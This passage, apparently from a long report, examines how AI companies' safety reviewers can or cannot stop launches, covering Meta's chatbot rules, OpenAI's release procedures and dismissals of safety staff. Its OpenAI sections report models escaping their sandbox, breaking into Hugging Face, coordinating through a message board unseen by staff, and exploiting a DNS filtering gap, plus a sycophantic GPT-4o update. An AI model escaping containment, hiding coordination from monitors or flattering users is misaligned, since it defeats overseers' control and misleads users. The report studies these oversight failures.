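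The dispute concerned a publication, not a product launch, so it reveals little about whether Gebru's team could have stopped a launch. But whichever account was right, other reviewers could conclude that a prominent colleague had lost her job after a disagreement with management.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during layoffs that cut 10,000 jobs. The team had helped designers and engineers apply Microsoft's AI principles to their products, and a reorganisation a few months earlier had already reduced it to a handful of people. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI rules. It said it was still committed to responsible AI and had, over several years, increased the number of people working on it in that office and in product teams. By this account, the work continued elsewhere in the company. However, reviewers who move into product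 teams are likely to report to managers who want to launch.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, approved chatbot rules that the company later called an error. The news agency Reuters obtained the rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the products. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, which carried the story in August 2025, the rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false information about a public figure if they added a disclaimer.

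The document listed the approval of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, all of whom were responsible for raising objections.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but Stone said it had not revised other passages the reporters had flagged. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey called the inclusion of the passages "inexplicable" and pointed out that Meta had left them in place until the press found them.

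If Meta's explanation is right, several departments approved rules on children without noticing a serious mistake, which is possible in a 200-page document. But the same rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, which suggests that someone had considered where the limit should be. Some of the reviewers may have read the passages and accepted them.

One possible reason is in the document, which described its standards as the limits of acceptable behaviour, not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" outputs. A reviewer working through hundreds of examples might have asked only whether each one was worse than the last one the company had allowed. The reviewers may also have relied on each other, as Skilling relied on Causey and Buy at Enron. A lawyer could have checked only whether the rules were legal and assumed that the ethicist had dealt with the ethical questions.

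Adding more reviewers does little good if they rely on one another. If four reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of spotting a dangerous rule and read it independently, the chance that at least one spots it is about 94 percent. If the other three sign because the first one has, the chance is still 50 percent.

### What the court documents revealed

On 15 August 2025, Senator Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records and give them to Congress so he could learn how the rules had come about (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Much of what is now public came instead from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. In November 2025, he won the right to include records about chatbots. Meta had argued that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible",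 according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

The records, which became public in January 2026 and date mostly from early 2024, show staff objecting while Meta was releasing chatbots designed for companionship. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic companions presented as under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such companions. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, questioned whether Meta wanted its products to be known for sexual conversations with teenagers.

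The table shows what happened to the main proposals, based on the messages described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

| Issue in early 2024 | What staff wanted | What colleagues said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' romantic chats with companions presented as minors | Block them | Block them |
| Sexual conversations | Some objected to building chatbots for sexual or romantic use | Block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers; let adults have "racier" ones |
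| Overall strictness | A stricter set of limits | "Less restrictive than proposed" |
| Parental controls to turn the chatbots off | Introduce them | Reject them |

Zuckerberg's colleagues wrote all of these messages, so they report his views secondhand. Stone accused New Mexico of cherry-picking and said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The first two rows of the table give that reply some support. But the evidence on parental controls suggests that staff were overruled. An employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had "pushed hard" for the controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. In the same exchange, employees discussed romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

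The messages do not show how the passages about children entered the written rules, or whether Sinha, Davis or Clegg approved them. The chief executive's wish for fewer restrictions may have influenced the reviewers who signed off, but no document made public in January proves it.

Written limits were also only part of the problem, because a reviewer who approves a set of rules has not established that the chatbot will follow them. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor who testified as an expert witness for New Mexico, cited Meta's own tests, in which chatbots broke the company's content policies 67 percent of the time in the worst result. In January 2026 Meta withdrew its AI companions from teenagers until it had built a new version.

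The trial produced large penalties but no ruling on who was responsible for the chatbot rules. *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 a jury found 75,000 wilful violations of the state's consumer protection law and awarded $375 million. The jury considered whether Meta had misled people about its platforms. A judge then considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance (New Mexico Courts, 2026). Neither question required the court to decide who had approved what. By August the total had reached $942 million, and the judgment included five years of supervised reform (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026).

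Evidence from another trial that month suggests that some warnings may have reached Meta's senior executives in a weaker form. The case, brought by a group of states, concerned Instagram and Facebook, not chatbots. MLex (2026) reported that a member of Instagram's well-being team had passed on an in-house lawyer's advice that a slide presentation on the team's research should be "buttoned up" for senior executives, so that its contents would not expose them to litigation. Lawyers had also replaced "worried" with "caring deeply", a change that a Meta employee testified was not significant. The advice at Instagram, if staff followed it, would have kept information from executives deliberately, whereas lawyers at General Motors failed to pass warnings up. Fifty-one attorneys general announced a proposed settlement of the case in August, according to the California Attorney General's office,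 so a jury may never assess that evidence.

### Signing and being overruled

Meta's reviewers did not stop the chatbots, for two reasons. Some objected but were overruled, at least on parental controls, and others approved rules that the company disowned as soon as outsiders read them. Most proposals for protecting reviewers deal with the first problem. A veto, a secure job or a right of appeal to the board would have helped the employees who wanted parental controls, but would not have changed the decisions of reviewers who were willing to approve the rules.

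A reviewer's approval can also do more harm than an overruled objection. Sinha's objection left a written record that an expert had considered the product indefensible, and New Mexico's lawyers could use it two years later. An approval instead leaves a record that an expert accepted the product, so a product manager who doubts a rule may reasonably drop the matter after seeing that the chief ethicist accepted it.

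One remedy is to make each reviewer record which parts they examined and why they accepted the riskiest ones. A reviewer who has to justify in writing a rule that allows romantic conversations with children is more likely to hesitate than one who only signs the front page. A second reviewer, who has not seen the first one's opinion, could also read a sample of the approved rules. Neither step requires giving reviewers new power over launches, but both take time, which product teams were already reluctant to give.

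### Automating the reviews

Meta was meanwhile reducing the number of decisions that human reviewers made. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) described internal documents setting out a plan to automate up to 90 percent of the company's risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve updates to Meta's apps before the updates could reach billions of users, which gave the assessors something close to a veto. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person still reviews some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team usually decides whether to request a human review.

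Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people still handled "novel and complex issues". However, the documents showed that it was considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions. A former executive said that launching faster with less scrutiny would create more risk.

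Automation could solve some of the problems that reviewers described in the interviews. An automated review would not depend on someone risking their career or befriending a product manager, and every team would have to complete the questionnaire, including those that used to avoid the ethics staff. Human reviewers had also approved the chatbot rules, so human review did not guarantee safety.

But the system relies on what a product's builders report, so it can miss any hazard they overlook or play down. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Letting the team decide when to call in a human reviewer has the same weakness as General Motors' "customer convenience" label. Meta's audits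 could catch a wrong label, but they would prevent harm only if they happened before launch.

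## OpenAI: who can stop a release

OpenAI, the frontier lab that makes ChatGPT, publishes its procedure for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, whereas outsiders learned who made which decisions at Meta only from leaked rules and court records. At OpenAI, safety staff advise, the chief executive decides, and a board committee can intervene. The company has also withdrawn one model update and paused training more than once, so readers can compare the procedure with what people did.

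### What the Safety Advisory Group can do

OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on the most serious dangers of its models. The current decision process comes from a later version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It counts a harm as severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

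Each capability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has worked out what the safeguards should be.

Before OpenAI releases the model that could help a user break into hospital computers, staff run automated tests and send the results to the group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for further testing, such as having experts try to misuse it. If the model counts as High for cyberattacks, staff write a second report listing the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones.

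The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk for the company. Leaders can also go ahead without hearing from the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can only advise on a launch. At NASA, a chief engineer who refuses to accept a risk forces the decision up a level, but at OpenAI the person who can reject the group's advice already makes the final decision.

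The group's members also depend on the people they advise. OpenAI's leaders appoint them for one-year terms and choose the chair, who settles disagreements within the group. The leaders could decline to reappoint a member who recommends against two launches in a year. The chief executive can also designate the executive who most wants to release the product. The group has committed to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for small problems but makes it harder to recommend a three-month delay when one is needed.

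The group does make the final decision on one question, which is whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This makes it harder for a product team to keep a release from the group by calling it a minor update, as General Motors' engineers kept the ignition switch from safety staff by calling the stalling an inconvenience. The rule works only if somebody brings the unclear case to the group.

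Overriding the group would also leave some trace. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive material. The company promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but it does not promise to disclose whether the group disagreed.

### The committee that can overrule the chief executive

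The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI made it independent in September 2024, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Together with the full board, it has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Its members at that time were Zico Kolter, the chair and a computer science professor; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a member until then. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse decisions made by the company's leaders.

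When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The other committee members sat on both boards, but Kolter sat only on the foundation's, so at least one member had no duty to the business.

On paper, this is stronger than anything the reviewers at Meta or Enron could appeal to. But the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests, so the directors learn about a risk from the people whose decision they are supposed to check. Enron's Audit Committee was in the same position when its auditors replaced "extreme" with "significant" on a slide. The framework allows the committee to review any decision, but rejected recommendations do not go to it automatically. A rule that sent it every rejected recommendation before launch would add little work, since rejections should be rare.

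Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the committee has used its authority. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. If it never has, outsiders can't tell whether it saw no need to intervene or didn't dare to. Groups that rate AI companies' safety practices lack this information too.

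OpenAI's newest governance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves this approval chain in place. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the new document refers readers to the same appendix of the older one for details of who approves a release. OpenAI wrote the new framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and California can fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. The new framework also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary share in the oversight for European purposes.

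Under this document, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable, with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation as one input, so the rule is not an independent veto.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure to listen to its own testers concerned a danger that the Safety Advisory Group had no reason to consider. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. In early May it published a frank post-mortem on how the update came to be released, *Expanding on what we missed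 with sycophancy*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 8 on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the main score counts for 80 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each score counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, so training can produce a flattering model even if nobody intends it.

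The update passed its automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users and compared their behaviour with that of users who didn't have it. Those with the update seemed to like it, and The New York Times later reported that they were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. But some of the expert testers who try a model by hand before release had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch the update despite these impressions, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

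In fairness to whoever decided, the warning was vague. The testers were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, but the company had no test for it. Still, the trial's numbers could not have resolved the testers' doubt. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a model that flatters them will do well in a trial that measures whether they like it.

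OpenAI's formal safety framework did not help here. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks the framework covered. The version dated 15 April, ten days before the update, moved persuasion out of the framework because such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Sycophancy differs somewhat from persuasion, and the old version might well have missed it too. Still, the testers had only their opinion, and no body was responsible for weighing it independently of the launch.

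OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality, as "blocking concerns" in its safety review. It said it would hold back a launch over such problems even if it could not measure them precisely and trials with users looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testing by hand, build tests for sycophancy, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

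Under this rule, testers no longer need a number to back up their sense that something is wrong before anyone can act on it. But OpenAI did not name anyone who could invoke the rule against an executive's wishes. If testers again have vague doubts and the trial again looks excellent, the same people will decide whether the doubts are serious enough to block the launch.

### Compressed tests and a test in India

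Reviewers can also lose the chance to stop a release if they have too little time to form an opinion. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date of GPT-4o's original launch that May, and that safety staff had to fit the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. Invitations to a launch party went out before the tests were finished. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

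Staff did complete the tests, and there is no sign that the model would have failed longer ones. But when the launch date is fixed, anyone who finds a serious problem on the sixth day of seven has to argue for cancelling the launch, and most people would rather not do that unless they are certain.

An earlier episode involved the joint safety board through which OpenAI and its main partner, Microsoft, reviewed releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's new model. It later confirmed that some experiments had included an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only afterwards. Enron had also closed deals before anyone completed the approval form.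 In both cases the company could proceed before reviewers gave their approval, so the reviewers' honesty made little difference.

### Safety under the head of research

In July 2026 OpenAI changed who manages its safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving, and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reported that an executive in charge of both would take over Heidecke's role.

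Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group and the leader of the safety organisation oversee the policy together. If the vice-president has inherited the leader's duty, the same person is now responsible both for the research and for helping the group hold it to the rules. The vice-president presumably also has a large say in the pay and promotion of the people who write the test reports.

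In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had gone further and disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described this as part of a restructuring. PCWPlus' *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, a Hungarian account of the same report, dates the disbanding to the end of July and adds that the work went to existing teams, including the biological and cyber risk teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recorded that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

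Both accounts may be partly true, because a team can keep its name while most of its work moves elsewhere. Splitting the work by subject has the advantage that biologists, who are the best judges of biological risks, can assess them. But it can also hide problems that span subjects. General Motors took years to identify a defect because its switch and airbag specialists worked separately. Similarly, an AI system that is skilled at hacking and tends to evade its monitors may look tolerable to each specialist team, so somebody has to be responsible for assessing the combination.

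Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has argued for making safety part of development, which is the core argument for embedding safety staff. The events of that summer give it some support. Most of the repairs OpenAI made in August and September were changes to the systems in which it trains models: stricter isolation, fewer shared services, and monitors that read a model's internal activity as it works. A separate safety department could have demanded these changes, but researchers and engineers had to build them. Safety staff who sit with those engineers are also more likely to hear that a training run has started to behave oddly.

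All this concerns finding and repairing hazards, but it does not explain who objects when a repair would delay a release that a vice-president has promised. An engineer who helps build a safeguard may be the wrong person to certify that it is good enough, so Brockman's approach needs a second reviewer. OpenAI's current rules provide only the Safety Advisory Group's advice and a board committee that may not hear of it.

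### The August pause

OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff while dealing with the worst known failure of its controls. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the barriers separating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A service the models were exploiting became unstable on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's later disclosures.

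Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had been working together for months before the break-in, leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Independence would not have helped reviewers object to the message board, because none of them had seen it.

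In response, OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. A longer pause followed, which the company announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

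OpenAI gave two causes: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company came to that view on 7 August, the day Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which the company had never given to a model before.

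The finding about Astra is the best evidence that embedded reviewers at OpenAI can slow a launch. The company had agreed on the threshold and published it in advance, so Astra's testers did not need to persuade a reluctant executive that hacking was dangerous. When a result exceeds the threshold, the person who wants to continue has to justify it. The GPT-4o testers had no such threshold, and their doubts had no effect.

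Without the internal record, I can only guess how much the tests would have achieved if the break-in hadn't happened. But having just broken into someone else's computers, OpenAI was plainly in a poor position to ignore a warning about hacking. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a wider shift in the AI companies' thinking about scaling safely, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Rules alone had produced a milder response before, when OpenAI tightened its controls in June as its models neared the top threshold for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

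OpenAI also did not say who ordered the pause. The announcement has no named author and attributes every decision to "we". Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, so Altman or someone acting for him presumably gave or approved the order. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause or the board's committee pressed for it. This matters because an executive who is free to decide on a pause can also decide when to end it.

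The framework was also out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still revising it when one did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that a rewrite was under way. The rule to halt development applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and some Astra training continued in August under new security requirements. OpenAI both wrote those requirements and judged them sufficient. It has since released Astra models to the public.

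One change that month gave staff something close to a power to stop work. When the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that *Columbia*'s engineers faced, because the people who want to continue have to show that the alarm is false. Whoever stops the work is following an instruction instead of defying a manager. However, the rule covers only training and testing, not the decision to release.

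### The September pause

The first known test of the rule came a month later. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞.

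That is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August. The delay doesn't show that anyone was reluctant to act. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed, which would make the delay an equipment fault. Either way, authority to stop a model is of limited use without a working way to stop it.

OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. It again did not name the person who gave the order.

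| When | What stopped | What set it off | The part reviewers played |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The GPT-4o update, after release | The model's behaviour with users | Expert testers had voiced doubts before the launch |
| July 2026 | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | None known; staff had not seen the message board |
| August 2026 (announced) | Some training for two weeks; the largest run for longer | The break-in, and tests of Astra | Tests indicated that Astra might be Critical |
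| September 2026 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | An agent's access to the internet | Monitors raised the alarm and staff investigated |

There is no public evidence in any of these cases that OpenAI stopped because a named reviewer objected. Some objections may have succeeded without becoming public, since a two-week delay after a private conversation would not make the news. But the stops that OpenAI has explained followed an event or a measurement, and in the one documented case where people had misgivings, the company went ahead with the launch.

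The pauses also slowed OpenAI's research, which counts in its favour because a company that cared only about appearances could have chosen a less disruptive measure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

### David Robinson's resignation

Rules and alarms depend a good deal on the people who operate them. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay criticizing its culture. The company also dismissed employees that month.

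A resignation essay is one person's view, and people who leave in protest are not a fair sample of a workforce. Those who stay may be more content, or may have unvested stock. Robinson's subject still bears on Brockman's argument, because if safety is everyone's job, its strength depends on what everyone thinks will happen to a colleague who slows things down. Steven Oakley's account of General Motors illustrates how much one colleague's fate can matter. A separate reporting line gives safety staff some protection even in a bad culture, much more than they would have on an integrated team.

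Brockman could fairly answer that a separate department does not fix a bad culture. NASA's engineers had their own budget and a formal right of dissent, yet some still felt that managers dismissed their views on Starliner. That is a reason to want both a separate department and a good culture, and OpenAI's reorganisation moved it away from having a separate department.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

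The newest rules put checks earlier in a model's development. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for these documents to become safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model. In research, the model works in a sealed environment without internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. In external deployment, customers get it. A model has to pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence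 falls short.

Checking a model before staff use it is an improvement. The Hugging Face break-in involved a research model that the company never intended to sell, so a review held only before public release would not have caught it. The earlier check also lets reviewers object before marketing has a launch date. Stopping a model at that stage disappoints far fewer people, because only researchers have used it and customers aren't yet expecting it.

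OpenAI has also built a central system, called Control Room, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and if Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. This addresses the technical part of September's delay.

The human side of review has changed less. According to 日本時事新聞, the board's committee oversees the process, and the Safety Advisory Group *may* examine the decision at each stage. A model could therefore move from research to staff use without the group examining it. The published account describes no veto for the people who conduct the reviews and no protection from the managers whose models they fail.

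The Safety Advisory Group still only makes recommendations about releases, but it now has the final say when people disagree about whether OpenAI should disclose a safety incident to the public. Any employee can propose such a disclosure.

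## Dismissals at OpenAI and the law on raising safety concerns

OpenAI's disclosure rule lets employees speak up inside the company, but speaking to outsiders is riskier. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

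None of the three is known to have tried to stop a launch. But their former colleagues still review models, and now have to guess what might happen to them if they object.

### Two accounts of the October dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let two outside groups examine its internal records of the incident: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

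The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three published a four-page letter. They had addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In it they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They urged OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR.

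Each of them also described on social media what OpenAI had told them.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job"; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
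| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

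The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This wording suggests that this work was part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it.

Later in October, it was reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging service Signal were set to delete automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

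Disappearing messages would suit someone passing on secrets, but also someone who routinely protects private conversations. The deleted chats can no longer show whether Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from everything he shared, as the researchers' letter says he did. An employer with valuable secrets has a legitimate reason to object to work conversations that leave no record, particularly a few months after its own models broke into another company. Wang's explanation accounts for her access to the inbox, but the published reports don't establish whether she opened it after the recruiting work ended.

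OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. But if it had said which rule was broken and how, a reviewer could avoid doing the same and keep talking to METR. Without that information, the safest course for a reviewer is to talk to outsiders as little as possible, even when the job requires it. In their letter, the researchers describe former colleagues as already afraid to speak, though the researchers had left and were hardly neutral.

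### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. In all, they sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place, although the September suspension had run only until 1 October.

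According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two other employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

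If the report is accurate, the two employees found the right problem early and told people with the power to fix it. OpenAI later gave their view some support when it announced that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That result somewhat overstates how good the monitors are, because the engineers who built them knew what had happened. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the lawmakers, who could not compel one because they were in the minority party.

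### Adult mode and earlier dismissals

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws*, a press release from Demand Progress, which campaigns for such laws.

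Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for sexual discrimination, which she denies. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public can't check either account. The timing raises suspicion, but someone who objects to a product can also commit misconduct, and employers must sometimes be able to dismiss people who have objected.

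In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. Beiermeister's objection may have contributed, but the decision came more than two months after she had left. Someone who objects to a launch can therefore lose their job even if the company later shelves the product, and colleagues may remember the job loss better than the reversal.

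OpenAI had already dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. They were Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling future AI systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that Aschenbrenner maintained his discussions with outsiders were normal at OpenAI, and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. The Korbak and Balesni cases raise the same problem. Safety researchers need to discuss their work with people at other organisations, and a company whose informal practice is looser than its written policy can find a violation in almost anyone's messages once it decides to look.

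### Who is protected under California's SB 53

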